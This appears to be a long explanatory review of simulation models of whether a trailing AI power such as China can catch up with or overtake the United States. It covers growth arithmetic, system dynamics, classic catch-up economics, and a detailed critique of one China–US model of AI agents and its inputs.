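# Can a trailing AI power catch up with or overtake the leader? Simulation models of capability, compute and output, and their assumptions

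## What do models of catch-up between AI powers simulate?

Models of catch-up between AI powers are sets of equations that describe how two or more countries develop over time, starting with one ahead in artificial intelligence and another behind. A computer runs the equations forward in steps, usually of months or years, to show how the gap changes. Most of these models are meant to represent the United States and China, even when the countries are called "nation A" and "nation B".

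The leader is the country or bloc that starts ahead, and the follower is the one that starts behind. They keep these names even if their order changes during the simulation. Catch-up means that the gap between them narrows, even if the follower stays well behind. Overtaking means that the follower passes the leader on a stated measure. The choice of measure matters because a country can be ahead on one and behind on another.

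### Capability, compute and output

Capability is how well a country's best AI systems perform, regardless of how many people use them. Compute is the hardware available to train and run those systems. Output is the economy's total production, measured like GDP.

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) collects figures showing that a country can lead on one measure and trail on another. In 2023 American developers released 109 notable foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) and Chinese developers released 20. Yet 83% of Chinese enterprises regularly used generative AI, against 65% of American ones. The United States led in end-to-end automation, by 24% to 19%. In 2019 China had about 770 million workers to America's 159 million and, by the paper's figures, a larger capital stock, but it produced $14.6 trillion of output against America's $21.5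 trillion.

Even the ranking by compute depends on the measure. The same paper gives a count of 5,381 data centres in the United States and about 449 in China, but it also cites a Chinese white paper that estimates China has 39% of the world's "intelligent" computing capacity and the United States 31%.

Capability, compute and output are only loosely linked in these models. More compute raises capability, but with diminishing returns. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. A lab must also divide its chips between research and serving paying customers. And a follower can gain capability without much compute of its own through diffusion, the spread of technology from leader to follower by copying, trade, publication or theft.

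Between capability and output stands deployment, meaning how widely the economy uses AI. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, treats the two as separate terms that multiply. Suppose the follower's technology is half as productive as the leader's, but its people and AI systems together supply twice as much labour per head. With equal capital per head, the two countries then produce the same amount per head. (Sytsma compares output per head, so a larger population gives a country no advantage there. In Qian and Liu's comparison of total output it does.)

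### Levels, growth and acceleration

A level is the size of something at a given date, growth is the change in that level, and acceleration is the change in growth. For example, Qian and Liu assume that China starts with 149.5 million AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and gains 5 million every year. The starting number is a level and the yearly gain is growth. Acceleration is zero because the gain stays the same. In a variant, the yearly gain rises gradually to about 6 million over twenty years, which is acceleration.

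"Growth" is still ambiguous here. Adding a steady 5 million a year increases the stock by 3.3% at first but by only about 2% after twenty years, so an economist would call it slowing growth. Growth at a constant percentage is exponential, and in that case a simple formula gives the time to overtaking.

Let the leader have size L and grow at rate g, and let the follower have size F and grow at the faster rate f. After T years the leader has reached L × e^(gT) and the follower F × e^(fT). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

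T = ln(L / F) / (f − g)

Take a leader that is 25% larger and a follower that grows two percentage points faster. The logarithm of 1.25 is 0.223, and dividing by 0.02 gives about 11 years. (If growth compounds once a year, at 3% and 5%, the answer is 11.6.)

The numerator is the log gap, the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. It is zero at parity and negative once the follower is ahead. Because the gap is logarithmic, the wait does not grow in proportion to the leader's relative size. Against a leader four times the follower's size, the same two points of extra growth need about 69 years, roughly six times as long as the 11 years in the earlier example. The result is far more sensitive to the denominator, the difference in growth rates. If the true difference is one point instead of two, the 11 years become 22, and if it is zero, the follower never catches up. Since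 that difference comes from subtracting one uncertain forecast from another, small errors in either forecast can affect the result more than everything else combined.

The log gap measures relative size, so it can narrow while the absolute gap widens. A leader of size 400 growing at 3% adds 12 in a year, while a follower of size 100 growing at 5% adds 5. The absolute gap grows by 7, although the follower has begun to catch up in relative terms.

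Sytsma classes a lead as extreme when the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within twenty years. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader's must grow about 26 percentage points faster each year, since 1.26 to the twentieth power is roughly 100.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) compares constant exponential growth with growth that keeps speeding up. If two countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative size never changes, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times the size. In the essay's equation for accelerating growth, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. A leader that is 25% larger therefore also grows 25% faster, and it pulls away from the follower even though the same equation applies to both.

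### Stocks, flows, delays and feedback

System dynamics models change using stocks, flows, delays and feedback. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the AI chips in a country's data centres. Flows add to or subtract from a stock, as deliveries and retirements do for chips. A delay is the time between a decision and its effect. Feedback is a chain of causes that loops back to where it began.

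A small invented example has all four. A country runs 100,000 AI chips. Each year, one in five goes out of service, and firms use the income from the chips to order new ones equal to 30% of the current fleet. If orders arrived at once, the fleet would grow by 10% a year. But if every order has to wait two years for a building and a grid connection, each year's arrivals equal 30% of the smaller fleet of two years earlier, and growth settles at about 6.4%.

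A second country with the same habits, but a wait of only one year, settles at a growth rate of about 7.8%. If the first country's fleet is 25% larger when both are growing steadily, the second overtakes it in about 16 years under the formula, even though it never orders a larger share of its fleet than the first does. Waits of this length are realistic. Sytsma uses estimates of 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre project and 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory.

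The loop from chips to income to new chips is an example of reinforcing feedback, which in a contest between two countries means any loop that widens the gap. In another such loop, better AI attracts more users, and their use supplies the data for better AI. Balancing feedback narrows the gap. The main example is diffusion, because the trailing country has more to copy the further ahead the leader is.

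In Gan's model, diffusion is a balancing feedback that weakens as the capability gap shrinks, closing about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stopped, diffusion alone would halve the gap every six and a half months but never close it completely. The follower needs its own research to draw level, and that research must outpace the leader's progress for the follower to overtake. Gan therefore distinguishes the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. In Gan's main scenario, the lag is six months and the catch-up time is twelve.

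The time needed to add capacity also differs by input. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) draw feedback loops for a nation and its adversary, in which growing use of AI exposes a shortage, the shortage prompts investment, and new capacity arrives late. A country that is strong in chips may grow for a while and then stall because it lacks enough electricity, cooling water or skilled staff.

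### What the modeller puts in

Models of catch-up take some quantities as fixed inputs (exogenous) and calculate others within the simulation (endogenous). A result in which the trailing power overtakes the leader is weaker evidence if the fixed inputs already favour the trailing power. In *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, Wilmes and van Waas (2024) simulate a dominant nation and a rising one that compete in autonomous weapons. Weapons purchases are endogenous, since each side reacts to what it believes the other has. Economic growth is exogenous, and Wilmes and van Waas give the rising nation the faster rate. They also let it run its weapons with fewer operators. When the rising nation finishes ahead, the result partly reflects these assumptions.

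Qian and Liu calibrate their model to GDP, meaning they choose its numbers so that it fits known GDP data. They pick the efficiency of human work that reproduces each country's GDP in 2010. Then they calculate what people would have produced in 2019 without AI, using that efficiency and most of the 2019 capital stock, and credit the rest of 2019 GDP to AI. This method guarantees an exact fit, so the fit is not evidence that AI produced the remainder, which would also include the effects of every other improvement during the decade.

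Other calibrations are based on less data. Gan takes the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the resulting numbers as illustrative. Sytsma has good measurements for some parameters, such as capital's share of income, and uses the spread of smartphones to estimate how quickly a lead in deployment fades. Sytsma had no similar evidence for how strongly deployment improves technology, and so tries values across the full range from zero to one.

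A Monte Carlo simulation runs a model many times with parameter values drawn at random. Sytsma made 4,000 runs, and Wilmes and van Waas made 5,000. The result is the share of runs that end in a given outcome. That share depends on the ranges the values are drawn from, so it can't simply be read as the outcome's probability. For example, one of Sytsma's parameters determines whether a technology lead reinforces itself (above zero) or fades (below zero). Its values are drawn evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs assume that a lead reinforces itself.

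### The main models

The table lists the models in order of publication. An earlier version of Wilmes and van Waas's model appears in Wilmes's master's thesis at Delft, *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (2023). The weakest entry is *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024), a preprint that simulates five countries with made-up growth rules and only ten runs.

| Model | Year | What it simulates | Can the follower overtake? |
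|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmes and van Waas | 2024 | Two nations' spending on autonomous weapons and the fleets they build | Yes; the rising nation wins 74% of the runs that become arms races |
| *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* | 2024 | Five countries' investment in AI and their returns from it | Sometimes; Germany finishes above China in one run of ten |
| Forethought | 2025 | The GDP of countries or blocs whose growth keeps accelerating | Not if both follow the same curve; diffusion may keep the follower close |
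| Qian and Liu | 2025 | Chinese and American output over twenty years as AI agents join production | "Potentially", if AI produces independently of human workers |
| Sytsma | 2026 | Gaps in technology, deployment, hardware and income between two blocs | No; the leader starts with every advantage, and the follower can at best approach parity |
| Clancy and Naugle | 2026 | A nation and an adversary that build up AI resources and attack each other's | Open; the model consists of diagrams, with no simulation yet |
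| Gan | 2026 | The capability of a leader and a follower, with or without an agreed pause | Yes, if the leader advances more slowly than the follower's own research |

Only some of these are system-dynamics models in the strict sense. Wilmes and van Waas built theirs from stocks, flows and delays in Vensim, a system-dynamics program. Clancy and Naugle use the same method but have so far only diagrammed the feedback loops. Sytsma and Gan use a few differential equations, which describe how fast each quantity changes. The equations include feedback, but they track only a few gaps or capability levels, while a full system-dynamics model would have many stocks.

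The remaining models are simpler. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* is a set of monthly update rules, and Forethought's is a single growth equation. Qian and Liu calculate output year by year using production functions, formulas that compute output from workers, capital and AI agents. The number of agents and the quality of the AI follow schedules set in advance, and higher output never gives either country more agents or chips.

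## What did earlier economics say about followers catching up and overtaking?

In Gan's model, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. This rule has the same form as a 1966 equation that two economists wrote with farmers and company managers in mind, and the idea behind it is older. Most of the earlier theories explain why a follower gets closer to the leader. Explaining how a follower overtakes the leader requires an extra assumption, and economists have disagreed about what it should be.

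### The advantage of starting late

The Harvard economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron gave the best-known account of why a late start can help. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he called Marx's claim that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future only half true. He accepted that Germany had broadly followed England, but argued that late industrialisers often industrialised differently, and grew faster once they had begun.

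Late starters could grow faster because they could adopt existing technology. A country building its first modern factories could install the latest machines without having to invent them or work through all the older models. But late starters also lacked capital, skilled workers and entrepreneurs, and needed substitutes for them. In a review essay, Fishlow (2003) summarises the pattern Gerschenkron found. England could industrialise through markets, Germany relied on large banks to supply capital, and Russia, which was further behind, relied on the state. The further behind a country was, the more it tended to favour large plants, heavy use of machinery and forced saving.

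Gerschenkron drew mostly on countries that industrialised. Fishlow objects that the many failures of development are now more prominent than the successes, and that Gerschenkron paid too little attention to the classes and interests that compete to control an interventionist state. The point about failures matters for forecasting, because the successful cases are evidence that a late start can lead to rapid growth, but not of how often it does.

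### The Nelson–Phelps equation

Nelson and Phelps (1966) gave an equation for this kind of borrowing in a paper on education, *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They had noticed that better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques earlier than their neighbours, and wanted to know what this implied for growth.

They distinguish two levels of technology. T is the "theoretical" level, the best practice that would prevail if every new technique spread instantly. A is the level that people have put into practice. T grows at a constant rate λ, which is exogenous. In their first model, A is simply what T was a certain number of years ago, and more education shortens the delay. Nelson and Phelps thought this unreasonable, because people should adopt faster when they have more to gain. Their second model therefore ties the speed of improvement to the size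 of the gap:

dA/dt = Φ(h) × (T − A)

The left side is the improvement in A per year, h is the level of education, and Φ(h) is the share of the gap that the follower closes each year, which rises with education. Dividing both sides by A turns the improvement into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = Φ × (T − A) / A

Suppose that the frontier T grows by 2% a year and Φ is 8%. (The numbers are only for illustration.) When T is four times as high as A, the follower grows at 24% a year. When T is twice as high, it grows at 8%. By the time T is only 25% higher, the follower's growth has dropped to 2%, the same as the frontier's, and the catching up stops. The lasting gap comes from setting the follower's growth rate equal to λ and rearranging:

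(T − A) / A = λ / Φ

Here that is 0.02 / 0.08, or 25%. A follower that starts at a quarter of the frontier's level reaches about 60% of it after ten years and 73% after twenty, but never gets above 80%.

Doubling Φ to 16% halves the lasting gap to 12.5%, so better education brings the follower permanently closer. Doubling the frontier's growth to 4%, with Φ back at 8%, widens the gap to 50%, but the follower then reaches any given level about 10 years after the frontier did, instead of about 11. This matters when people describe one country's AI as so many months behind another's, because a gap in performance and a lag in time can move in opposite directions.

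The follower can't overtake the frontier under this rule. As A approaches T, the follower's improvement shrinks towards zero while the frontier keeps moving, so the gap stops closing well before parity. This result mostly reflects the equation's assumption that the follower only adopts technology and does no research of its own. Gan's model removes the limit by letting the follower do research.

This model does not apply directly to two countries, because T in the original paper is a stock of available knowledge that the leader could also trail. Later economists replaced T with a world frontier. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) builds a model of this kind from the decisions of individual firms, and in the long run every country grows at the frontier's rate. A country growing more slowly eventually falls so far behind that adoption becomes easy and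 its growth recovers, while a country growing faster runs out of technology to copy and slows down. Schools, management, credit and institutions determine how far behind the frontier each country settles, but not its long-run growth rate.

Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that a follower running short of things to copy has to switch from imitation to innovation, and that large established firms may have enough power to block the switch. By this argument, the policies and companies that brought a country close to the frontier may stop it from getting any further.

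### Leapfrogging

However, followers do sometimes overtake leaders. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) starts from figures for GDP per head, in which the Netherlands was well ahead of Britain in 1700 but behind it by 1820. Britain was ahead of the United States in 1870 but far behind by 1950. The paper's explanation is that normal progress strengthens the leader, but occasionally a new technology arrives for which the leader's experience is of little use.

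The model has two countries, Britain and America, with equal workforces. Both produce food equally well, and food production never improves. In manufacturing, workers become more productive as their country's total past output grows, though each gain is smaller than the last. This experience doesn't spread to the other country, because people pass on these skills mostly through personal contact. Consumers spend more than half their income, for example 60%, on manufactured goods.

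Britain starts far ahead in manufacturing, so it makes all the manufactured goods and America grows all the food. If the two workforces are equal in size and people spend 60% of their money on manufactured goods and 40% on food, British wages are 1.5 times American wages. Only Britain gains manufacturing experience, so its lead keeps growing and would last forever if nothing else changed.

Then a new technology appears that is better than the old one at equal experience, but nobody has any experience with it yet. Suppose a British worker makes 100 units with the old technology, and a beginner in either country makes 80 with the new one. British firms have no reason to switch. But if the American wage is 1 and the British wage is 1.5, a unit costs 1/80, or 0.0125, to make in America with the new technology, and 1.5/100, or 0.015, to make in Britain with the old. American firms can therefore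 undercut British ones despite being less productive, and they enter the market.

They could not do so if the new technology were too poor at first. At 60 units per worker, an American unit would cost 0.0167 and Britain would keep the market. With μ as the share of spending on manufactures, the condition is

(1 − μ) / μ < A₂(0) / A₁ < 1

where A₂(0) is what a beginner produces with the new technology and A₁ is what an experienced British worker produces with the old. In the example, the new technology has to start somewhere between 67 and 100 units. Below that range nobody adopts it, and above it Britain adopts it too.

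Once American firms start using the new technology, they learn quickly because they are on the steep early part of its learning curve, while Britain is on the flat part of an old one. British workers' wage advantage shrinks, and their real wages may fall. If American productivity passes Britain's, America moves all its workers into manufacturing and Britain starts to grow food. Britain could then overtake America in the same way when the next technology arrives.

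British firms could see all this coming and still not switch. In the model a firm's experience benefits every other firm in the country, so each one does best by keeping the old method while others pay for the learning. As all of them reason in the same way, nobody moves. Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for the result:

- The leader's wages must be much higher than the follower's.
- The new technology must look unproductive at first to people experienced in the old one.
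- Experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new one.
- The new technology must eventually turn out much better.

The mechanism also depends on the leading country's government being passive, and Brezis and colleagues acknowledge that a well-informed government might gain by paying firms to switch early. Their historical data do not test the mechanism, because many things besides wages changed over the centuries in which leadership passed from one country to another. The paper also suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States at the time, but Japan did not do so.

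### Using a technology instead of inventing it

In an Oxford doctoral thesis, the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2021) explained the same changes of leadership differently. He argued that the country that gains the most is the one that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, even if somebody else invented it. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and combines well with other inventions. Spreading it takes large numbers of ordinary engineers, so Ding puts most weight on the education and training that produce them. Other scholars of international politics usually argue that a country rises by dominating a "leading sector", a new and fast-growing industry in which it can earn monopoly profits.

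Ding developed the argument in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, discusses the book's three historical cases. In the First Industrial Revolution, Britain spread machinery across many industries, helped by mechanics' institutes that held night lectures and associations that connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs. In the Second Industrial Revolution, Germany had outstanding chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely and pulled ahead in productivity. In the late twentieth century, Japan led in consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and further through the American economy, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

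Japan is the most informative case because the two theories predict different outcomes. If leading sectors decided the matter, Japan should have overtaken the United States, and it didn't. But Kang, one of the reviewers, argues that Japan had far too few people to match America's total output, and that its failure to reform its economy explains more than the spread of computers does. Ding replies that economic power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came close, with about 85% of American GDP per head and 71% of total American GDP in the early 1990s. Those two figures are inconsistent, because Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, which at 85% of American GDP per head would give about 43% of total American GDP. The 71% presumably comes from a different way of converting yen into dollars. Kang's objection is therefore stronger than Ding's reply suggests,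 at least if overtaking means passing the leader in total output.

Probably the hardest objection comes from Wei and Solingen, who point out that Ding does not specify in advance which schools and institutions will spread a technology well. This risks crediting a country with good institutions because the technology spread there. Ding concedes that the book leaves this open, but answers that the institutions have changed over time, from night lectures to computer science degrees, while their function has stayed the same. That is a fair point about history, but it doesn't help anyone choosing a number for how fast a country will adopt a technology.

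Drezner has a related complaint, that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Ding points to attempts to spot them early, such as counting how many different fields of technology a new invention's vocabulary turns up in among patents. Drezner also notes how long the process takes, with decades between a technology's appearance and its effect on productivity. If AI were as slow, much of its effect could fall outside the twenty years that Qian and Liu simulate. (Wei and Solingen wonder whether AI might be an exception, because it could replace workers and drive its own spread.)

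Ding's book examines whether new technology drove Britain's lead in productivity and, if so, how. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, Ding said that the book does not fully explain why Britain became a great power.

### Two ways past the leader

In these theories a follower can pass the leader through a change of technology or through better use of the same technology.

A change of technology in AI would mean a new way of building or running it that made the leader's experience nearly worthless. Some of the conditions set by Brezis and colleagues look hard to meet. The leader's data centres would probably still be useful, so it would keep much of its advantage. In the 1993 model, labour is the only input, and low wages make an immature technology affordable. But a technology that replaces workers saves less money where wages are low, so a low-wage follower may have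 less reason to adopt it.

The Nelson–Phelps equation can represent better use of the same technology if T has its original meaning, knowledge open to everyone. Leader and follower then both trail T, and each has its own Φ. If T grows by 2% a year, a leader with a Φ of 8% stays at 80% of T, while a follower with a Φ of 12% settles at about 86% of T, which is 7% above the leader. A follower that starts at 50% of T passes the leader after about 13 years without inventing anything.

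All of this depends on the frontier being open to both countries. If the leader's own laboratories create the frontier and the leader uses each advance at once, the leader is at T, and the follower cannot overtake it, however quickly the follower adopts new technology. The leader may also be the better user of the technology. Ding judges that the United States is better placed than China to train the engineers who would spread AI through an economy, which in this equation would leave the leader further ahead.

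## How does the China–United States simulation of AI agents work, and what did it find?

In Qian and Liu's simulation, China has more workers, capital and AI agents than the United States but uses them less efficiently. Whether its larger quantities make up for its lower efficiency depends mostly on AI's role in the equations. China gains ground when AI agents produce goods and services by themselves, but gets hardly any closer to the United States when AI only helps human workers.

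The equations come from an earlier paper by Qian and Liu, *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025), which covers China alone. The equations hold the workforce and the capital stock constant for twenty years, so all growth comes from AI. The number of AI agents rises by the same amount every year, and AI capability follows an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. The two countries never trade with, copy or react to each other, so any catch-up has to come from their different starting points and schedules.

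### Five ways to put AI into an economy

Model 1 has no AI at all. Output depends on people and capital:

Y = φ₀ × N^α × R^(1−α)

Y is output, N is the number of workers and R is the capital stock. The exponent α, about 0.59 in both countries, sets how much workers count relative to capital, so that 1% more workers adds about 0.59% to output and 1% more capital about 0.41%. The efficiency of human work is φ₀. With the workers and capital of 2019 but the efficiency of 2010, the equation gives China $9.0 trillion of output and the United States $15.8 trillion, or 1.75 times as much. (Qian and Liu print $15.9 trillion, probably a misprint, since $15.8 trillion fits both the equation and their own ratio.)

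Model 2 adds AI as a helper. AI takes some of the capital away from human workers and in return makes them more productive:

Y = φ₀ × N^α × R_H^(1−α) × (1 + γ × (R_A / R_H)^β × (1 + δs)^β)

The new symbols are:

- R_H is the capital that people use, and R_A is the capital that AI uses. Together they make up R.
- γ is the strength of AI's help, set at 0.55. If AI had as much capital as people do, even completely immature AI would raise output by 55%.
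- β, set at 0.35, makes the returns diminish. Doubling AI's capital relative to people's increases the gain by only about 27%.
- s is AI capability, which climbs from near 0 towards 1 along the curve s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))). Here t is the year of the simulation, k is the speed of the climb and t₀ is the year in which s reaches one half.
- δ, set at 0.20, is how much capability matters. Fully mature AI uses its capital 20% better than completely immature AI.

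The number of AI agents appears nowhere in this equation, so China's lead in agents makes no difference in Model 2.

Model 3 brings the agents in by multiplying all of Model 2's output by a network factor:

1 + η × (A / N)²

A is the number of agents and η is the strength of the network effect. The square comes from Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. But this factor depends on agents per worker, and the United States has 28 per 100 workers while China has 19.

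Model 4 turns the agents into a second workforce:

Y = φ_H × N^α × ((1 − ω)R)^(1−α) + φ_A × A^α × (ωR(1 + δs))^(1−α)

Total output is the sum of what people produce (the first term) and what AI produces (the second). ω is the share of the capital stock that AI uses. φ_H is the efficiency of human work, the same number as φ₀ in Model 1, and φ_A is AI efficiency. The other symbols mean what they did before. AI now competes with people for capital instead of helping them. This is the first of the models in which the total number of agents matters, and China has more than three times as many as the United States.

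Model 5 is Model 4 with the network factor from Model 3 applied to AI's output but not to people's.

### Where the numbers come from

| Input | China | United States | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers (N) | 770 million | 159 million | Employment in 2019 |
| Capital (R) | $99.6 trillion | $69.1 trillion | Penn World Table, 2019 |
| Weight of labour (α) | 0.586 | 0.597 | Labour's share of income in 2019 |
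| AI agents at the start | 149.5 million | 44.5 million | Estimated users of generative AI at work in 2024 |
| New agents each year | 5 million | 1.49 million | Reports on new agents in China; same percentage for the United States |
| AI's share of capital, Models 2 and 3 | 15% | 15% | Share of Chinese firms using generative AI in 2023 |
| AI's share of capital, Models 4 and 5 (ω) | 5% | 15% | Judgement, based on surveys |
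| Efficiency of human work (φ₀, φ_H) | 90 | 532 | Fitted to GDP in 2010 |
| AI efficiency (φ_A) | 483 | 688 | Fitted to GDP in 2019 |
| Speed of the S-curve (k) | 0.38 | 0.30 | Spread of the internet in China; lower adoption in the United States |
| Midpoint of the S-curve (t₀) | Year 5 | Year 3 | Releases of DeepSeek and ChatGPT |

The simulation's initial "agents" are people who use AI. For China, Qian and Liu estimate how many people use generative AI for work by multiplying its 230 million users by 65%. That percentage comes from a worldwide survey, McKinsey's *The state of AI in early 2024* (2024), and is the share of respondents whose organisations regularly used generative AI, not a share of Chinese users. The American number has a firmer basis. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) describes a nationally representative survey in which 28% of employed Americans had used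 generative AI for their job. Applied to 159 million workers, that gives about 44.5 million.

Qian and Liu base the yearly growth on a different count, using reports that more than 10 million new AI agents appear in China each year. These agents must be programs, not people. Because not every agent does productive work, they consider anything from 3 to 10 million plausible and choose 5 million.

In Models 2 and 3, Qian and Liu assume that 15% of all capital in both countries goes to AI, based on a report that 15% of Chinese enterprises had adopted generative AI. In Models 4 and 5, they lower China's share to 5% because a survey found that more Chinese than American organisations use generative AI but fewer have fully implemented it. The software company SAS commissioned the survey, *Global Market Research*, which counted organisations that were only running initial tests as users, according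 to NBC Connecticut. Qian and Liu also use the same adoption figures to justify giving the United States the slower S-curve, although s is supposed to measure how good AI is, not how many firms use it.

The value of γ, the strength of AI's help, is based on a single experiment. Researchers at Microsoft, GitHub and MIT ran it, although Qian and Liu attribute it to Google. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked software developers to write a small web server as fast as they could, and those with an AI assistant finished 55.8% faster. Studies of broader groups of developers have all found smaller gains, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), and the largest peer-reviewed field experiment found a gain about half as large. The 2023 experiment also tested only one programming task, while γ applies to everything an economy produces.

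The value of β has an even weaker basis. Qian and Liu cite a forecast that generative AI could raise labour productivity by 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and then set β to 0.35, the midpoint of that range. But β is an exponent that governs diminishing returns, not a yearly growth rate.

The last important input is AI efficiency. To calculate it, Qian and Liu take the part of 2019 GDP they credit to AI and convert it into output for a given number of agents and amount of capital. The conversion assumes that both countries had 100 million AI agents in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. It also combines capital in constant dollars (for China, FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for China* gives $99.6 trillion in 2017 dollars) with GDP in current dollars, so the output credited to AI also includes a decade of inflation.

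The size of the capital stock has little effect on simulated output because Qian and Liu fit the efficiencies to GDP afterwards, so a larger stock produces lower efficiencies and almost the same output. FRED's revised series puts China's capital in 2019 at $127 trillion in 2021 dollars, but it grows by the same factor between 2010 and 2019 as the older series, about 2.5. The efficiencies of 483 and 688 depend on how each country's capital is valued and on its own α, so they are not on quite the same scale, and their ratio is only a rough guide to how much better American AI is.

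### When AI only helps people

Qian and Liu compare Models 2 and 4 with AI receiving 15% of the capital in both countries. Their equations and inputs give the following output in that case, in trillions of dollars:

| | China, start | China, year 20 | United States, start | United States, year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a helper (Model 2) | 11.0 | 11.1 | 19.3 | 19.5 |
| AI as a producer (Model 4) | 17.0 | 20.8 | 19.4 | 21.3 |

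With AI as a helper, the United States produces about 1.75 times as much as China at the end of the run, the same ratio as in Model 1. Almost all of the benefit from AI comes at the start. Giving up 15% of their capital lowers Chinese workers' output by about 6.5%, and the help from AI then raises it by about 30%, for a net gain of 22%. Over the next twenty years the gain rises only to 23.4%, because only capability changes and it has little weight in the equation.

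An immediate gain of 22% is very large compared with other estimates. Qian and Liu's earlier paper cites a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.53% to total factor productivity (output from given amounts of labour and capital) over ten years. The same paper finds that the best division of capital in China is 24% to AI and 76% to people. By the equation, that division would raise the final gain only from 23.4% to about 24.2%.

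The American gain stays slightly above the Chinese one throughout. Qian and Liu attribute this to better computing infrastructure and more efficient collaboration between people and AI. But Model 2 gives both countries the same γ, β, δ and share of capital going to AI. The American curve is higher because the S-curve starts earlier there, and because American output depends slightly less on capital, so workers lose less when some of it goes to AI. After twenty years the two gains differ by only about 0.2 percentage points. The much bigger gap in output comes from a difference in the efficiency of human work that was already in Model 1.

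Network effects barely change output. In Model 3, they raise American output by 0.31% at the start and 0.87% at the end, and Chinese output by 0.15% and 0.42%. China gains less because, although it has more agents, it has almost five times as many workers to spread them over. These figures correspond to an η of 0.04, but the list of inputs gives 0.07, a value taken from a study of LinkedIn. With 0.07, the gains at the end would be about 1.5% for the United States and 0.7% for China. The earlier paper calls network effects "key accelerators" of growth, but in its simulation they add only 0.40% to China's output by year 20.

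### When AI produces by itself

In Model 4, China's output rises by 22% over the twenty years and America's by 10%, so the American lead shrinks from 14% to about 3%.

China's advantage comes from its starting number of agents, which is also one of the least reliable inputs. At the start, AI produces half of China's output and less than a quarter of America's, so similar growth in AI's output raises China's total more. Qian and Liu attribute the advantage to the rapid growth of China's agents, but they gave both countries the same percentage growth in agents, and AI's own output rises by about the same proportion in each, 44% in China and 43% in the United States.

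The comparison also uses a 15% share of capital for AI in China, not the 5% in the list of inputs. With 5%, China would start at $14.3 trillion and reach only $16.7 trillion.

Model 5 adds network effects to AI's output, and its published figures do match the listed inputs. Network effects raise American output by 0.13% at the start and 0.44% at the end, and Chinese output by 0.10% and 0.33%. The American gain is larger because the United States has more agents per worker, even though AI makes up a larger share of China's economy.

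### The case for overtaking

China does not overtake the United States in any of these results. Qian and Liu then make two further changes to Model 4 that make overtaking possible. Both changes improve China's position and leave the American schedule unchanged.

The first is faster growth in the number of agents. As no standard count of AI agents exists, Qian and Liu look at the number of industrial robots that each country installed each year from 2014 to 2023, and fit a curve to each:

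China: 56,612 + 16,674t + 1,088t²

United States: 26,648 + 2,416t − 140t²

The last term shows that installations were speeding up in China and slowing down in the United States. Qian and Liu use this to justify letting China's yearly gain in agents rise by 20% over the run, but they chose the 20% figure themselves rather than deriving it from the robot data.

A chart of the result shows a small rise in China's output above its earlier path. Adding up the yearly gains gives China about 259 million agents after twenty years instead of 249.5 million, or 4% more, which raises AI's output in the equation by about 2%. Qian and Liu nevertheless call the expansion in the scale of AI use significant.

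The second change is to AI efficiency, and it matters far more. Qian and Liu hold the American value at 688 for the whole run and let China's approach it:

φ_A (China) = 688 / (1 + Δ)

Δ is the American lead. To estimate it, they use the gaps between the best American and Chinese models on four tests, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), questions with images (MMMU), mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval). Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of its yearly AI Index, gives gaps of 17.5, 13.5, 24.3 and 31.6 percentage points at the end of 2023, an average of 21.7. A year later the average was 3.4. Qian and Liu read these as leads of 21.7% and 3.4% in economic efficiency, which puts China at 565 in 2023 and 665 in 2024. They then fit a curve:

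Δ = Δ₀ × e^(−(t / 4.27)^5.89)

Here t is the number of years since 2019, and Δ₀, the initial lead, is about 0.42 because 688 is about 42% higher than 483. (The printed formula has the exponent 5.89 in a different place, but only this version reproduces the benchmark values of 565 and 665.) China's AI efficiency barely changes in the first two years. It reaches about 500 in the third year, 565 in the fourth and 665 in the fifth. In the sixth year it almost equals the American 688, and it stays at that level.

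The shape of this curve depends on two numbers, 4.27 and 5.89, chosen to fit two benchmark gaps. As with the calibration to GDP, an exact fit was guaranteed, so it is no evidence for the curve. The larger assumption is that test scores measure AI efficiency. A model can match another's score on a mathematics test without producing as much for the firms that use it, particularly if those firms have fewer chips to run it on or less experience with it.

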